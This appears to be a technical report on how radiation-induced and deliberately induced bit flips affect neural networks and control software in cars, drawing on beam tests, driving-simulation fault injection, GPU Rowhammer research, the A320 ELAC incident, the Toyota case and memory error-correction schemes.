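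With the L2 cache on, the chip failed significantly sooner when idle than when multiplying matrices. According to NASA, the matrices kept pushing the operating system's data out of the cache, along with any flips in it. On an idle chip, that data stayed in the cache, where a flip could remain until the processor read it. The chip also lasted longer when the engineers unloaded device drivers, which have access to the operating system's memory.

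The differences between the configurations were hard to see with the L2 cache off. The small L1 cache cannot hold as much critical data, and NASA concluded that switching off the L2 cache improves reliability.

The test supports the idea that the time a value spends in a cache matters, but it used a single chip, and NASA inferred the cause without observing the flips. The main memory was outside the beam, so it always supplied correct copies. In a car, particles reach the main memory too. Switching off a cache also slows the processor, so a computer that must process every camera frame by a deadline may miss some deadlines.

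### Neutrons for the road, protons for space

NVIDIA's Orin, the predecessor of Thor, is a more relevant chip for cars. *NVIDIA Orin System-on-Chip* (Ditty, 2022) describes an 8-nanometre design for ASIL B with 12 main processor cores and a separate safety section, where further cores run in lockstep. However, the published radiation tests of Orin appear to be proton tests for space missions.

The most informative test is reported in *Proton evaluation of single event effects in the NVIDIA GPU Orin SoM* (2024). The test used the error-reporting system built into the Arm-based chip to identify where faults occurred, not just whether the output was wrong. The paper also reports the first radiation errors observed in the graphics processor of this kind of embedded module. An earlier proton test of two modules from the Xavier family, Orin's predecessor, had found none there. In Xavier's main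 processor, the most sensitive parts were the cache tags, which record the memory address that each line of data belongs to. A bit flip in a tag can assign intact data to the wrong address.

Slater, Rutherford and colleagues (2023) tested the larger Orin AGX module for possible use in US Space Force missions in *Single Event Effects and Total Ionizing Dose Radiation Testing*. Total dose, the damage that builds up from radiation, matters on a satellite but hardly at all in a car.

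A fast proton can break up a nucleus in the chip much as a neutron does, so proton tests can show which circuits are weak. They don't directly give a failure rate for the road, because protons carry a charge and can disturb a circuit without hitting a nucleus, and because the mix of particles in orbit is different from the mix on the road. Slow neutrons add another uncertainty at ground level. In Rech Junior and colleagues' tests of two object detectors, slow neutrons caused about 25 times fewer silent corruptions than the same number of fast ones, but the number of slow neutrons on the road depends on the surroundings.

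The newest proton results suggest that testing the main chip alone is not enough. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) used a chip that combines Arm processors with programmable logic. All nine error episodes whose onset they recorded began under a 4-centimetre beam that also hit the main memory and other parts of the board, rather than under a 2-centimetre beam centred on the chip. The team recommends checking the accelerator's output from end to end and ensuring that a restart clears every place where a wrong value can persist.

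NVIDIA tests its manufacturing processes with neutrons. Gupta and colleagues use special test chips because the beam makes other components fail in a complete computer. Their charts identify the processes only as "Node A" and "Node B", though NVIDIA provides failure rates to its customers. A car maker can therefore get the rate at which bits flip in its chip's memory and flip-flops. To measure how often those flips change a driving decision, the car maker would have to put the finished chip in a neutron beam while it runs the car's own network.

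## Driving simulations with random and deliberately chosen faults

A wrong driving decision does not always lead to a crash. If a car's network misses a pedestrian in a single frame, the tracking software can usually fill the gap, and radar or another camera may still detect the pedestrian. The car's inertia also limits the effect of a single bad frame. If the frame triggers emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car that processes 30 frames a second slows by only about 1 kilometre an hour before the next frame cancels the command.

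A small error can be more dangerous if it persists. At 108 kilometres an hour, turning a typical car's front wheels 0.1 degrees too far moves it sideways by less than a millimetre in one frame. If the error lasts for two seconds and nothing corrects it, the car drifts more than a metre and leaves its lane. Normally the network detects the drift and steers back, but a flipped weight that causes the wrong steering may also make the network misjudge where the lane is, so that it doesn't steer back. Errors in distance can also persist. If the network overestimates every distance by 20%, a car set to stay 60 metres behind the one in front will follow at 50 metres.

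Researchers use closed-loop simulation to study how a fault affects the rest of a drive. The simulator generates camera images, the driving software calculates commands from them, and the simulator moves the car and generates the next images from its new position. A wrong command therefore changes the network's later input, and the software may correct the error or make it worse. Recorded video cannot show these effects because the recording stays the same whatever the network outputs.

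### Two flipped bits in openpilot

Zhao and colleagues used a tool called STAFI to run such tests on openpilot in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They flipped two bits in the weights of openpilot's neural network during the drive and left them flipped. Each run lasted up to 60 seconds and began with the car travelling at 35 miles (56 kilometres) an hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curve, slowing down at an intersection, stopping for an obstacle, and another car cutting in. The team ran each scenario 20 times with each of five types of fault, such as unwanted acceleration or steering to the left, for a total of 400 runs.

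A following-distance hazard occurred when the car was too close to the vehicle ahead and still gaining on it. The paper's example threshold is 2.5 seconds of travel, or 39 metres at the starting speed, so this hazard is not necessarily a near miss. The second hazard was leaving the lane. The table gives the share of runs with each outcome.

| Flipped bits | Time of the flips | Following-distance hazard | Lane departure | Hit the car ahead | Side collision |
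|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Dangerous moments | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Chosen by search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen by search | Dangerous moments | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Random bit flips caused following-distance hazards in only two of 400 runs and did not change the rate of lane departures. When a search program chose the bits and they were flipped at dangerous moments, over 85% of runs ended in a collision.

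The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing, probably because a flipped weight stays wrong, so the error is still present when a dangerous moment arrives. Steering faults caused hazards fastest. When the chosen flips steered the car to the right, it left its lane in every run, and the first hazard came after 1.3 seconds on average. Openpilot requires a driver to supervise it, but 1.3 seconds gives the driver very little time to react.

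The search program looks for the worst bits, so these percentages do not show how often a car would fail by chance. Two random flips among the 186 million bits in openpilot's convolution layers would hit any particular pair only about once in 17 million billion cases. Many other pairs may be just as harmful, but the search did not count them.

The random flips may also have been unusually mild. In the comparison runs, the team flipped only sign bits, which cannot make a weight enormous, while the search could also flip exponent bits.

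Another assumption is that ECC does not stop the flips. Zhao and colleagues used double flips because SECDED cannot correct two in the same word. It can detect them, though, and the computer could then reload the weights or hand control to the driver. If the two flips are in different words, SECDED corrects both. The results therefore apply mainly to computers that have no ECC or that keep using the data after ECC detects an error.

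Most runs used openpilot 0.8.9, an old version with FP32 weights. The team also tested version 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and FP16 weights, in two of the scenarios and found it vulnerable too. Deliberately chosen bit flips caused following-distance hazards in 35% of those runs and lane departures in 50%, compared with none in fault-free runs.

### Earlier driving simulations

Closed-loop fault injection dates to the late 2010s. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) describes two early tools. AVFI used software to imitate hardware errors in a car's sensors, processors and memory. Kayotee could also flip bits directly in the main and graphics processors and trace the errors through a closed-loop simulation.

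With a later tool, DriveFI, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two complete driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo. They expressed safety as a distance:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop

The car is safe as long as the margin is positive. In one example, a car is travelling at about 120 kilometres an hour with a margin of 20 metres when another car moves into its lane and cuts the margin to 2 metres. A fault then raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car can no longer stop in time. With the original 20-metre margin, it might have recovered.

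The team first injected 2,400 random faults into the results of graphics-processor instructions while DriveAV drove on simulated highways. About 1.9% of the faults silently changed a steering, throttle or brake command, and 7.35% made the software crash or hang. None of the silent errors caused a hazard. With no hazards in 2,400 injections, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.13% of such faults would cause one in those scenarios. The team assumed that ECC protected the registers, caches and main memory, so these tests did not cover lasting errors in the stored weights.

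To study longer errors, Jha and colleagues overwrote the software's outputs directly. A single wrong value at a random moment never caused a hazard, but holding the throttle at its maximum for 20 to 30 consecutive frames (about three to four seconds at the simulation's 7.5 frames a second) caused one in some runs. In another run with 30 bad frames, the software braked to compensate for the extra speed.

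They then used a statistical model of the car and its software to search for single errors that would be dangerous. In less than four hours, the search picked out 561 candidates from 98,400 possible errors. When the team simulated these candidates, 460 caused hazards, nearly all of them collisions with a pedestrian. The 460 errors occurred in only 68 of 7,200 frames, so even a badly wrong output was dangerous only at certain moments. The errors were extreme values written into the software's variables, not bit flips, so these results also don't show how often natural faults would cause failures.

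In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (2024), Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues compared random and deliberately chosen bit flips in neural network weights. Most of their tests flipped two bits of one FP32 weight. They tested openpilot and Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without human supervision.

| System | Flipped weight | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident | Control returned to driver |
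|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning by Cheating | Random | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
| Learning by Cheating | One of the 50 most influential | 14% | 14% | – |
| Openpilot | Random | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| Openpilot | One of the 50 most influential | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

In Learning by Cheating, which has no safety checks, every hazard ended in an accident. The 5.9% rate for random flips is close to the 6.25% chance that two random bits of an FP32 weight include the top exponent bit, so flips of that bit may account for most of the accidents. Random flips also caused more hazards in openpilot than in the STAFI tests, perhaps because they were not limited to sign bits.

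Openpilot had few accidents largely because it often detected a problem and handed control back to the driver, so that result depends on the driver taking over in time. Bit flips in the most influential weights caused far more hazards but slightly fewer handovers, which suggests that the safety checks missed many of the worst faults.

### Faults in perception, planning and control

A bit flip in the software that uses the network's results can do more harm than one in the network itself. *FaultGene* reports closed-loop tests in which the driving software ran on NVIDIA's Jetson Xavier or Orin modules while a separate computer simulated the road. The test bench injected one, three or five register flips at a time. Flips in perception, which includes the neural network that detects objects, generally did the least harm. Flips in planning did more, and flips in control, which sets the steering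 and speed, did the most. Control faults were especially harmful on sharp curves, as were planning faults during overtaking.

The test bench also measured how well later frames make up for lost ones. When 1% of camera frames were missing, the car completed 97% of its overtaking manoeuvres. With 10% missing, it completed only 55%, although it still succeeded in 94% of runs in which it just had to follow another car. A computer that regularly discards bad frames may therefore be safe enough in some situations but not in others.

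### Average and worst-case tolerance

These experiments measure two kinds of tolerance. A network's average tolerance is the share of random flips that do no harm, and its worst-case tolerance is the number of flips it can withstand when someone picks the most harmful ones. Openpilot has quite good average tolerance but very poor worst-case tolerance. The same is true of the image networks that often survived 100,000 random sign flips but could fail after two chosen ones.

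Tests with random faults cannot replace tests with deliberately chosen faults, or vice versa. Integer weights improve average tolerance, but three chosen bit flips in them made a simulated robot arm fail every time.

Particles strike at random, so average tolerance is the right starting point for estimating how often soft errors cause accidents across a fleet. The estimate must also include the rare flips that do great harm. Worst-case tolerance matters for deliberate attacks, because an attacker would target the harmful bits and avoid the millions of harmless ones.

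### Attackers who choose their bits

A few deliberately chosen bit flips can destroy the accuracy of even a large network. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack on the image classifier ResNet-18 that reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of 93 million bits.

Such attacks are possible on real hardware. In a Rowhammer attack, one program disturbs memory cells that belong to another. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 for workstations. They induced eight bit flips in the parts of its memory they tested. One flip in an FP16 weight was enough to reduce the accuracy of each of five image networks by 56 to 80 percentage points.

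The attack required ECC to be off. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that NVIDIA responded by recommending that customers switch it on. But in August 2026, the research computing consortium OSG (2026) warned its members about GPUThor, an attack that can overwhelm ECC by causing several flips.

ECC still limited the damage. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, GPUThor caused between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four graphics cards with ECC off. With ECC on, the researchers still saw double-bit errors and two triple-bit errors that the hardware corrected to the wrong value. On an A6000, the attack forced the graphics processor to reset about once every two hours, which stopped every program running on it. In a car, this could leave the driving software without its vision network until the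 processor restarted.

### Access to a car's computer

These attacks work only if the attacker's program runs on the same graphics processor as the network. Lin and colleagues assume a cloud computer that several customers share. A car's driving computer normally does not run strangers' programs, so an attacker would first have to break in, for example through a wireless connection or a corrupted software update.

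An attacker with full control of the computer would hardly need bit flips, because they could replace the weights or send false steering commands. Flips are more useful to an attacker whose program has few privileges and cannot write to the network's memory directly. An attacker could get such a program running if a car maker let downloaded apps share the driving computer's memory. Keeping other programs off that computer, or giving them separate memory, would remove much of the opportunity.

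Finding the most harmful bits generally requires a copy of the network's weights. Anyone can download openpilot's network, but an attacker would probably have to extract a manufacturer's private network from a car.

Time can also limit an attacker. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 attack on graphics memory took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce an effective flip. A car that reloads its weights at every start would usually undo one flip long before the attacker could produce several. But newer attacks cause many more flips, so car makers should not rely on this delay.

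The published attacks on graphics cards are also little guide to the memory in cars. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested 25 graphics processors with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but did not manage to compromise cards with the newer GDDR6X or GDDR7. Car computers commonly use another type, LPDDR, which consumes less power but does not guarantee safety. Lin and colleagues point out that earlier attacks succeeded against LPDDR, including one that used a graphics processor built into an Arm chip.

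OSG says that NVIDIA's security guidance covers the company's systems-on-chip, which include Orin and Thor, as well as its graphics cards. That does not mean anyone has shown that GPUThor works on a car's computer.

### Detecting corrupted weights

Rahaman and colleagues propose detecting attacks by monitoring the network's activations. Small counters in the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero, and a trained classifier classifies them as normal or abnormal. In tests, the system detected 95% to 98% of exponent flips, 90% to 93% of sign flips and 70% to 75% of fraction flips, which usually do the least harm. It also detected at least 93.8% of attacks designed to evade it.

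The classifier was less reliable with single random flips, detecting 91.3% of them with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%. If that rate applied to every camera frame, a car processing 30 frames a second would get more than one false alarm a second. Real flips are so rare that almost every alarm would be false. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

After detecting a fault, the system finds the affected layers and resets unusual weights to the layer's average. This raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 0.1% to 67.4% after one attack. After another, which flipped 100 sign bits, accuracy rose only from 29.3% to 46.9%. Reloading the weights from an intact stored copy would repair the model more completely.

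The team measured detection in software on a workstation card and estimated the hardware overhead from a circuit design. They expect the monitor to add less than 4% to the accelerator's area, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time per inference. They have not shown that the monitor works in a car chip.

Tahmasivand and colleagues check language models with software that regularly runs the model on a fixed test input and compares the result with a stored correct one. On a data-centre graphics processor, the software detected more than 94% of single flips and nearly all multiple flips, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. An exact comparison should cause few false alarms if the hardware always produces identical results, but it misses any flip that leaves the test output unchanged, even though that flip could still affect the results for other inputs.

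When the results differ, the software first clears the cache, which fixes the error if it exists only there. If the error remains, it locates the corrupted weights and recalculates their original values from a small amount of stored data. This is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

A driving network could use a similar test with a fixed camera image, but the test would have to run often. In the STAFI runs, flips that steered the car to the right caused a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average. A check every five seconds would often come too late, and the computer would also need time to repair the weights and correct the car's course.

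## Records of faults in deployed machines

Engineers can inject only the kinds of fault they have thought of. Machines in service run their real software on ageing chips under natural radiation, and they sometimes fail in ways that nobody planned to test. But a soft error leaves no trace once the computer restarts, so investigators have to infer the bit flip from its consequences.

Physics World's *Cosmic challenge* describes a Belgian voting machine that gave one candidate 4,096 extra votes in 2003. That number is 2¹², which a single bit can add to a stored total by flipping from 0 to 1. A bit flip is therefore a convincing explanation, but we can't tell from the number whether a particle or a weak memory cell caused it, and most failures leave even less evidence.

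### The A320 that pitched down

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose suddenly dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and the crew diverted to Tampa. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025), which reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) account.

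The dive lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. It probably happened during a switchover between the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that JetBlue blamed the second ELAC and replaced it.

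Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), describes the weakness as limited to one type of ELAC running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move far enough to overload the airframe. Airlines had to go back to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that soon fewer than 100 still had to be modified.

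ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* describes a software fix for newer aircraft and a hardware fix for older ones, which suggests that some computers had a faulty circuit. The alert points to a simpler reason. Some ELACs can load software while installed in the aircraft, and airlines had to swap the others for units that already contained the older version.

### What investigators have established

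The case for a bit flip depends on ruling out other causes. *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, says that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a particle strike. This method can't rule out causes that Airbus didn't think of.

The Sun was probably not the cause. According to SIDC, there was no burst of solar protons that day. Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, told Space.com that solar radiation was unremarkable (*Struck by a cosmic ray*). Both consider a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely.

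Investigators and regulators have been more cautious than Airbus. The NTSB calls the ELAC's software design a "possible contributing factor". EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the European emergency order in July 2026, uses the same phrase for a malfunction of the computer. Neither account mentions radiation. Three passengers have sued JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer. They allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault at ELAC switchovers across its fleet, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. A bit flip could have triggered the switchover, so the allegation doesn't rule one out, but a design error could also have moved the elevator without a flip.

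Accounts of a 2008 accident show how a suspected bit flip can come to be accepted as fact. A Qantas Airbus A330 dived twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring many people on board. Physics World says that investigators attributed the dives to a bit flip. SIDC says the investigators considered a flip extremely unlikely, and quotes their finding that a software limitation combined with a failing sensor unit caused the dives, with no mention of a particle.

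New software could make a chip more sensitive to particles, even though the chip itself doesn't change, because the software determines which bits matter and what happens when one is wrong. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, suggests that L104 may have contained a new rule that moves the elevator under certain conditions, and that a corrupted value could make those conditions appear to hold. Daniels (2026), a safety engineer, suspects in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that the other computer channels did not cross-check a new function and that the software did not keep spare copies of critical data, but stresses that this is a guess.

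The landing-gear software that Daniels helped write for the larger Airbus A380 did keep such copies. It stored every critical value three times, once with all its bits inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others.

The A320 incident is weak evidence about neural networks in cars. The ELAC ran conventional software, in which a single wrong value can trigger a command directly instead of being averaged with thousands of others, as in a neural network. Neutrons are also several hundred times as numerous at cruising altitude as at sea level. The incident is more relevant to the conventional software that plans a car's route and operates its brakes. If Airbus is right, a routine update made a previously tolerable bit flip dangerous, with no change to the hardware. Carmakers regularly send out such updates, so the results of fault tests on one version may not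 apply to the next.

### A bit flip on trial

Lawyers in the Toyota dispute argued over whether corrupted memory could make a car accelerate by itself. After many drivers complained of unintended acceleration, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine Toyota's electronic throttle. NASA reported its findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). The U.S. Department of Transportation quoted NASA engineer Michael Kirsch as saying his team found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

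Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went beyond what NASA had shown when he said there was no electronic cause, "Period" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*). Koopman (2014), who testified against Toyota, points out that NASA had limited time and information and did not exonerate the system. NASA's list of possible throttle faults included a particle-induced upset, but its engineers believed the main processor's memory had error correction, apparently because Toyota had told them so.

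The software expert Michael Barr and a team examined Toyota's code for about 18 months, and he concluded that the memory had no such protection. He presented the findings in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* as part of *Bookout v. Toyota*, a lawsuit over the crash of a 2005 Camry. The engine computer ran 24 programs, and one flipped bit in the operating system's data could stop any one of them.

The most dangerous task to lose was the one Barr called Task X, which read the accelerator pedal, calculated the throttle setting and ran most of the fail-safes. If it stopped, a separate task would keep the motor at the last throttle setting, whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

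Toyota kept second copies of many important variables, but not of the throttle command or the operating system's critical data. A watchdog timer was supposed to restart a malfunctioning computer, but it could not detect the loss of most tasks. Tests stopped each of the 24 tasks, and for 15 of them, no fail-safe responded in at least one trial. In one test with the cruise control set to 68 miles (109 kilometres) an hour, the Camry accelerated past 90 miles (145 kilometres) an hour with the throttle stuck, and no fail-safe intervened for 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the fail-safe acted only after the driver fully released the brake.

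These tests show what a bit flip could cause, but not that one occurred in the crash. Barr also found software errors that could corrupt the same memory without any hardware fault, and admitted that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. Restarting the car erased the evidence. Barr considered an undetected failure of Task X more likely than not, which is the standard of proof in a civil case. The jury found Toyota liable in 2013 but did not have to decide whether the memory had been corrupted or what had corrupted it.

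A rough calculation suggests that particles could explain few of the complaints. If the data that could stop a task filled one kilobyte and flipped at 692 FIT per megabit, the rate AMD measured in its 65-nanometre chips, the total would be 5.4 FIT. That is about two flips a year in a million cars driven for an hour a day, and only some of those would stop Task X. NASA counted 408 complaints about Camrys from the 2002 to 2006 model years that involved a throttle opening of more than 25 degrees and weak or unclear braking. Even in several million cars over several years, bit flips at this rate could account for only a fraction of these complaints, though a flip could still have caused any single crash.

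The complaints are also an unreliable measure. NASA found that complaints of unintended acceleration rose for all manufacturers immediately after media coverage of Toyota's investigations and recalls.

### Processors that keep making mistakes

Data centres have much better records, because their operators can compare thousands of similar machines and take a suspect one out of service. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes files that went missing after decompression at Facebook, now Meta. Engineers there traced the losses to one core of one processor. That core calculated 1.1⁵² correctly, but when it calculated 1.1⁵³ and rounded down, it returned 0 instead of 156. The software therefore treated the file as empty and skipped it.

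The core repeated the mistake whenever it received the same numbers, so a neutron could not have caused it. Engineers could trace the fault because they could reproduce it, which they cannot do with an error from a random strike.

Estimates of how many processors have defects from manufacturing or wear vary with the tests used to find them. Google engineers reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines in *Cores that don't count* (2021). *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023) covered more than a million processors at Alibaba and found 3.6 defective ones in every 10,000. Vavelidou and colleagues (2026) put the figure at roughly one in a thousand, nearly three times as high. All these figures omit defects that no test has yet exposed.

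Records from AI training also give a rate per hour. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained a language model on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 processors. Of 419 unexpected interruptions, the engineers attributed six to silent data corruption and 72 to faults in the processors' main memory. Six corruption events in 21 million processor-hours is about 280 FIT per processor. That is 28 times the limit of 10 FIT for an ASIL D chip, and it includes only corruption that someone noticed. The H100 is much larger than a car's chip and runs continuously at high power, so this rate can't be applied directly to cars.

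Defective processors also concentrate the risk in a few cars. Suppose one in 1,000 cars had a defective chip that silently produced a wrong result once every 100 hours. In a million cars driven for an hour a day, that would cause ten errors a day, compared with about four raw bit flips a day in the earlier estimate for the memory of one Tesla accelerator. The fleet would average 10,000 FIT, but each defective car would have a rate of ten million FIT and the rest would have no such errors.

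An average failure rate therefore poorly describes the danger to the people in that car. Masking also helps less, as with any persistent fault. ECC in memory does not correct a wrong multiplication, and repeating the multiplication on the same core may repeat the error.

Nobody has shown that the rate of one in 1,000 applies to cars. Carmakers demand different factory tests, and a car's computer runs for far fewer hours than a server. But it also has to withstand heat, cold and vibration for many years, and the Alibaba study found that some defects caused errors only when the processor was hot. A data-centre operator can test an idle server for hours, while a car has to be ready when its owner gets in.

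### What carmakers publish

No carmaker appears to publish how often bits flip in its cars' memory, how often ECC corrects them, or how many of its driving computers silently give wrong results. Public recall notices cover memory and computer failures, but mainly those that disable something the driver can see. In 2021, Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars because flash memory in the touchscreen computer wore out, which could disable the reversing camera. In January 2025, it recalled about 239,000 more because a short circuit in the car's computer could also disable the camera. Both were permanent faults with obvious symptoms. A temporary fault that made the computer miss one pedestrian would be unlikely to lead to a recall.

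After the NASA investigation, the US regulator said it was considering requiring crash recorders in all passenger vehicles. A recorder that stores speed and pedal positions can help show whether the driver braked, but not whether a bit flipped in the computer that failed to respond to the brake. To record evidence of that, the computer would have to save its own error reports before restarting. The A380 landing-gear software did this by storing a count of corrupted copies in memory that keeps its contents without power, but Daniels does not know how often the corruption occurred in service.

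Carmakers could collect much better data. ECC can report each error it corrects, and many cars already send diagnostic data to their manufacturers. The memory of one Tesla accelerator has an estimated fault rate of 3,840 FIT. At that rate, a million cars driven for an hour a day would have about 1,400 flips a year. If ECC covered that memory and the cars reported every correction, one year's count would give the true rate to within about 5%.

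Flips that change a driving decision would be much harder to count. At 10 FIT, the same million cars would have only about four such failures a year, among thousands of crashes with ordinary causes. Investigators would probably not recognise a crash caused by a bit flip, so the rate could be well above the limit even though no such crash has been confirmed.

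## Trials of protective measures

Crash records are unlikely to show whether a car's computer stays below 10 FIT, so engineers have to test its protection before the car goes on sale. They can protect the computer by repairing bits in memory, limiting the effect of a wrong number inside the network, or checking the arithmetic. Each measure misses some faults, so a car needs several.

### Check bits in memory

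The simplest protection is parity, which adds one bit to each group of bits so that the total number of 1s is even. If one bit flips, the count becomes odd and the hardware raises an error, but it can't identify which bit flipped. Two flips make the count even again, so the hardware doesn't detect them.

SECDED uses eight check bits for every 64 data bits, which adds 12.5% to the memory, and it can locate a single error. In the classic arrangement, 71 of the 72 bits are numbered 1 to 71. Check bits occupy positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and data fills the rest. Each check bit stores the parity of the positions whose numbers include its own when written as a sum of powers of two. For example, position 44 is 32 + 8 + 4, so check bits 32, 8 and 4 cover it. The 72nd bit stores the parity of the whole word.

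- **One flip, at position 44.** Checks 4, 8 and 32 fail, and these numbers add up to 44. The overall parity is also wrong, which means an odd number of flips. The hardware flips bit 44 back.
- **Two flips, at 44 and 13.** Position 13 is 8 + 4 + 1. Checks 4 and 8 each cover both flips, so they pass, while checks 1 and 32 fail and point to position 33, which is intact. But the overall parity is correct, so there must be an even number of flips. The hardware reports an error and changes nothing.
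- **Three flips, at 44, 13 and 7.** Checks 2, 4 and 32 fail and point to position 38. The overall parity is wrong, exactly as it would be after a single flip. The hardware "corrects" bit 38, which was right, and passes on a word with four wrong bits and no error signal.

Three flips can also fool the common variant that tells one flip from two by counting the failed checks.

Another option after a double flip in a neural network's memory is to set the affected weight to zero. Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) do this in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, giving each 16-bit weight its own SECDED code. Most weights are close to zero anyway, so zeroing one usually causes only a small error. With one bit in ten wrong, a small network for handwritten digits was more than 300% more accurate than with ordinary ECC. Its accuracy may still have been poor, because if the network was only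 guessing with ordinary ECC, at about 10% accuracy, a 300% improvement would bring it to about 40%. The method adds 47.5% to the area, largely because short words need proportionally more check bits. AMD's selective code instead saves circuitry by leaving the least important bits unprotected.

ECC also misses errors that start outside the memory, as the beam tests of NVIDIA's K40 suggested.

### Several flips in one word

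A single particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so designers avoid placing the bits of one word side by side. With four-way interleaving, a row of cells holds the first bit of words A, B, C and D, then the second bit of each, and so on. A strike that flips four neighbouring cells causes one flip in each word, and SECDED corrects them all. If the strike flips five cells, one word has two flips, which SECDED can detect but not correct. Interleaving needs no extra check bits, but it does not help when a faulty shared circuit corrupts many bits of the same word.

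Separate strikes can also flip two bits in the same word. A scrubber prevents this by repairing the first flip before a second strike arrives. At 15 FIT per megabit, a 72-bit word has about a 1 in 100 million chance of being hit during a year of continuous running. One of the Tesla accelerator's memories would hold about 4.2 million such words, and the chance that any of them is hit by two independent strikes in that year is about 2 in 10 billion. Scrubbing therefore adds little protection against independent strikes in a memory of this size.

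Scrubbing is more useful for finding worn cells. A word with a stuck bit may need correction at every read, and one more flip makes the word uncorrectable. The scrubber can't repair the stuck cell, but it reports the errors so that the computer can stop using that part of the memory.

Main memory can suffer much larger errors, such as when a failed driver circuit corrupts 32 bits at once. Ko and colleagues designed RangeGuard for such cases. It divides the possible values into numbered ranges and uses the check bits to protect only the number of the range each value falls in. If 0.5 turns into 2^127, the code recovers the original range and the hardware substitutes a typical value from it, perhaps 0.4. Flips that leave a value in its range don't use any of the correction capacity.

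Graphics memory typically has 2 bytes of check bits for every 32 bytes of data. Within that space, RangeGuard can handle up to 64 wrong bits per block, as long as they affect no more than two range numbers. In simulations, a small Llama model kept working with one wrong bit in a million and lost only a little accuracy at one in 100,000. Without protection, a single flip in a critical position could cause a significant loss of accuracy. An approximate value is useless for a memory address or a program instruction, so those still need ordinary ECC.

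### Why a modified cache line is harder to save

Parity is enough for a clean cache line, which the cache can reload. In a modified line, parity can detect an error but not correct it. Suppose the planning software has just changed the distance to the car ahead from 40 metres to 25, and only the cache holds the new value. After a parity error, main memory can supply only the old value of 40 metres.

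Designers can protect modified data in the cache with ECC, or make the cache write every change to main memory immediately so that a second copy always exists. The second method increases memory traffic and requires ECC in main memory.

Lyons describes an Arm processor for cars that treats an error in an address tag as if the data were missing from the cache, and fetches the line again. This works only for unmodified lines, since fetching a modified line again could return an outdated value. For errors in a small, fast memory outside the cache, the processor uses a "hold and repair" scheme, in which it pauses while a circuit corrects the error, then continues without involving the software. The pause has to be short enough for the program to meet its deadlines.

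### Accepting flips to save energy

Some designers deliberately let bits flip by lowering the memory's voltage until its weakest cells fail, then train the network to work with the errors. *MATIC* (2017) tested this on a purpose-built 65-nanometre chip. Training the network around the chip's own memory errors reduced total energy use by a factor of 3.3 and the memory's energy use by a factor of 5.1. Cells in the weight memory also gave early warning, so the chip could adjust its voltage as conditions changed.

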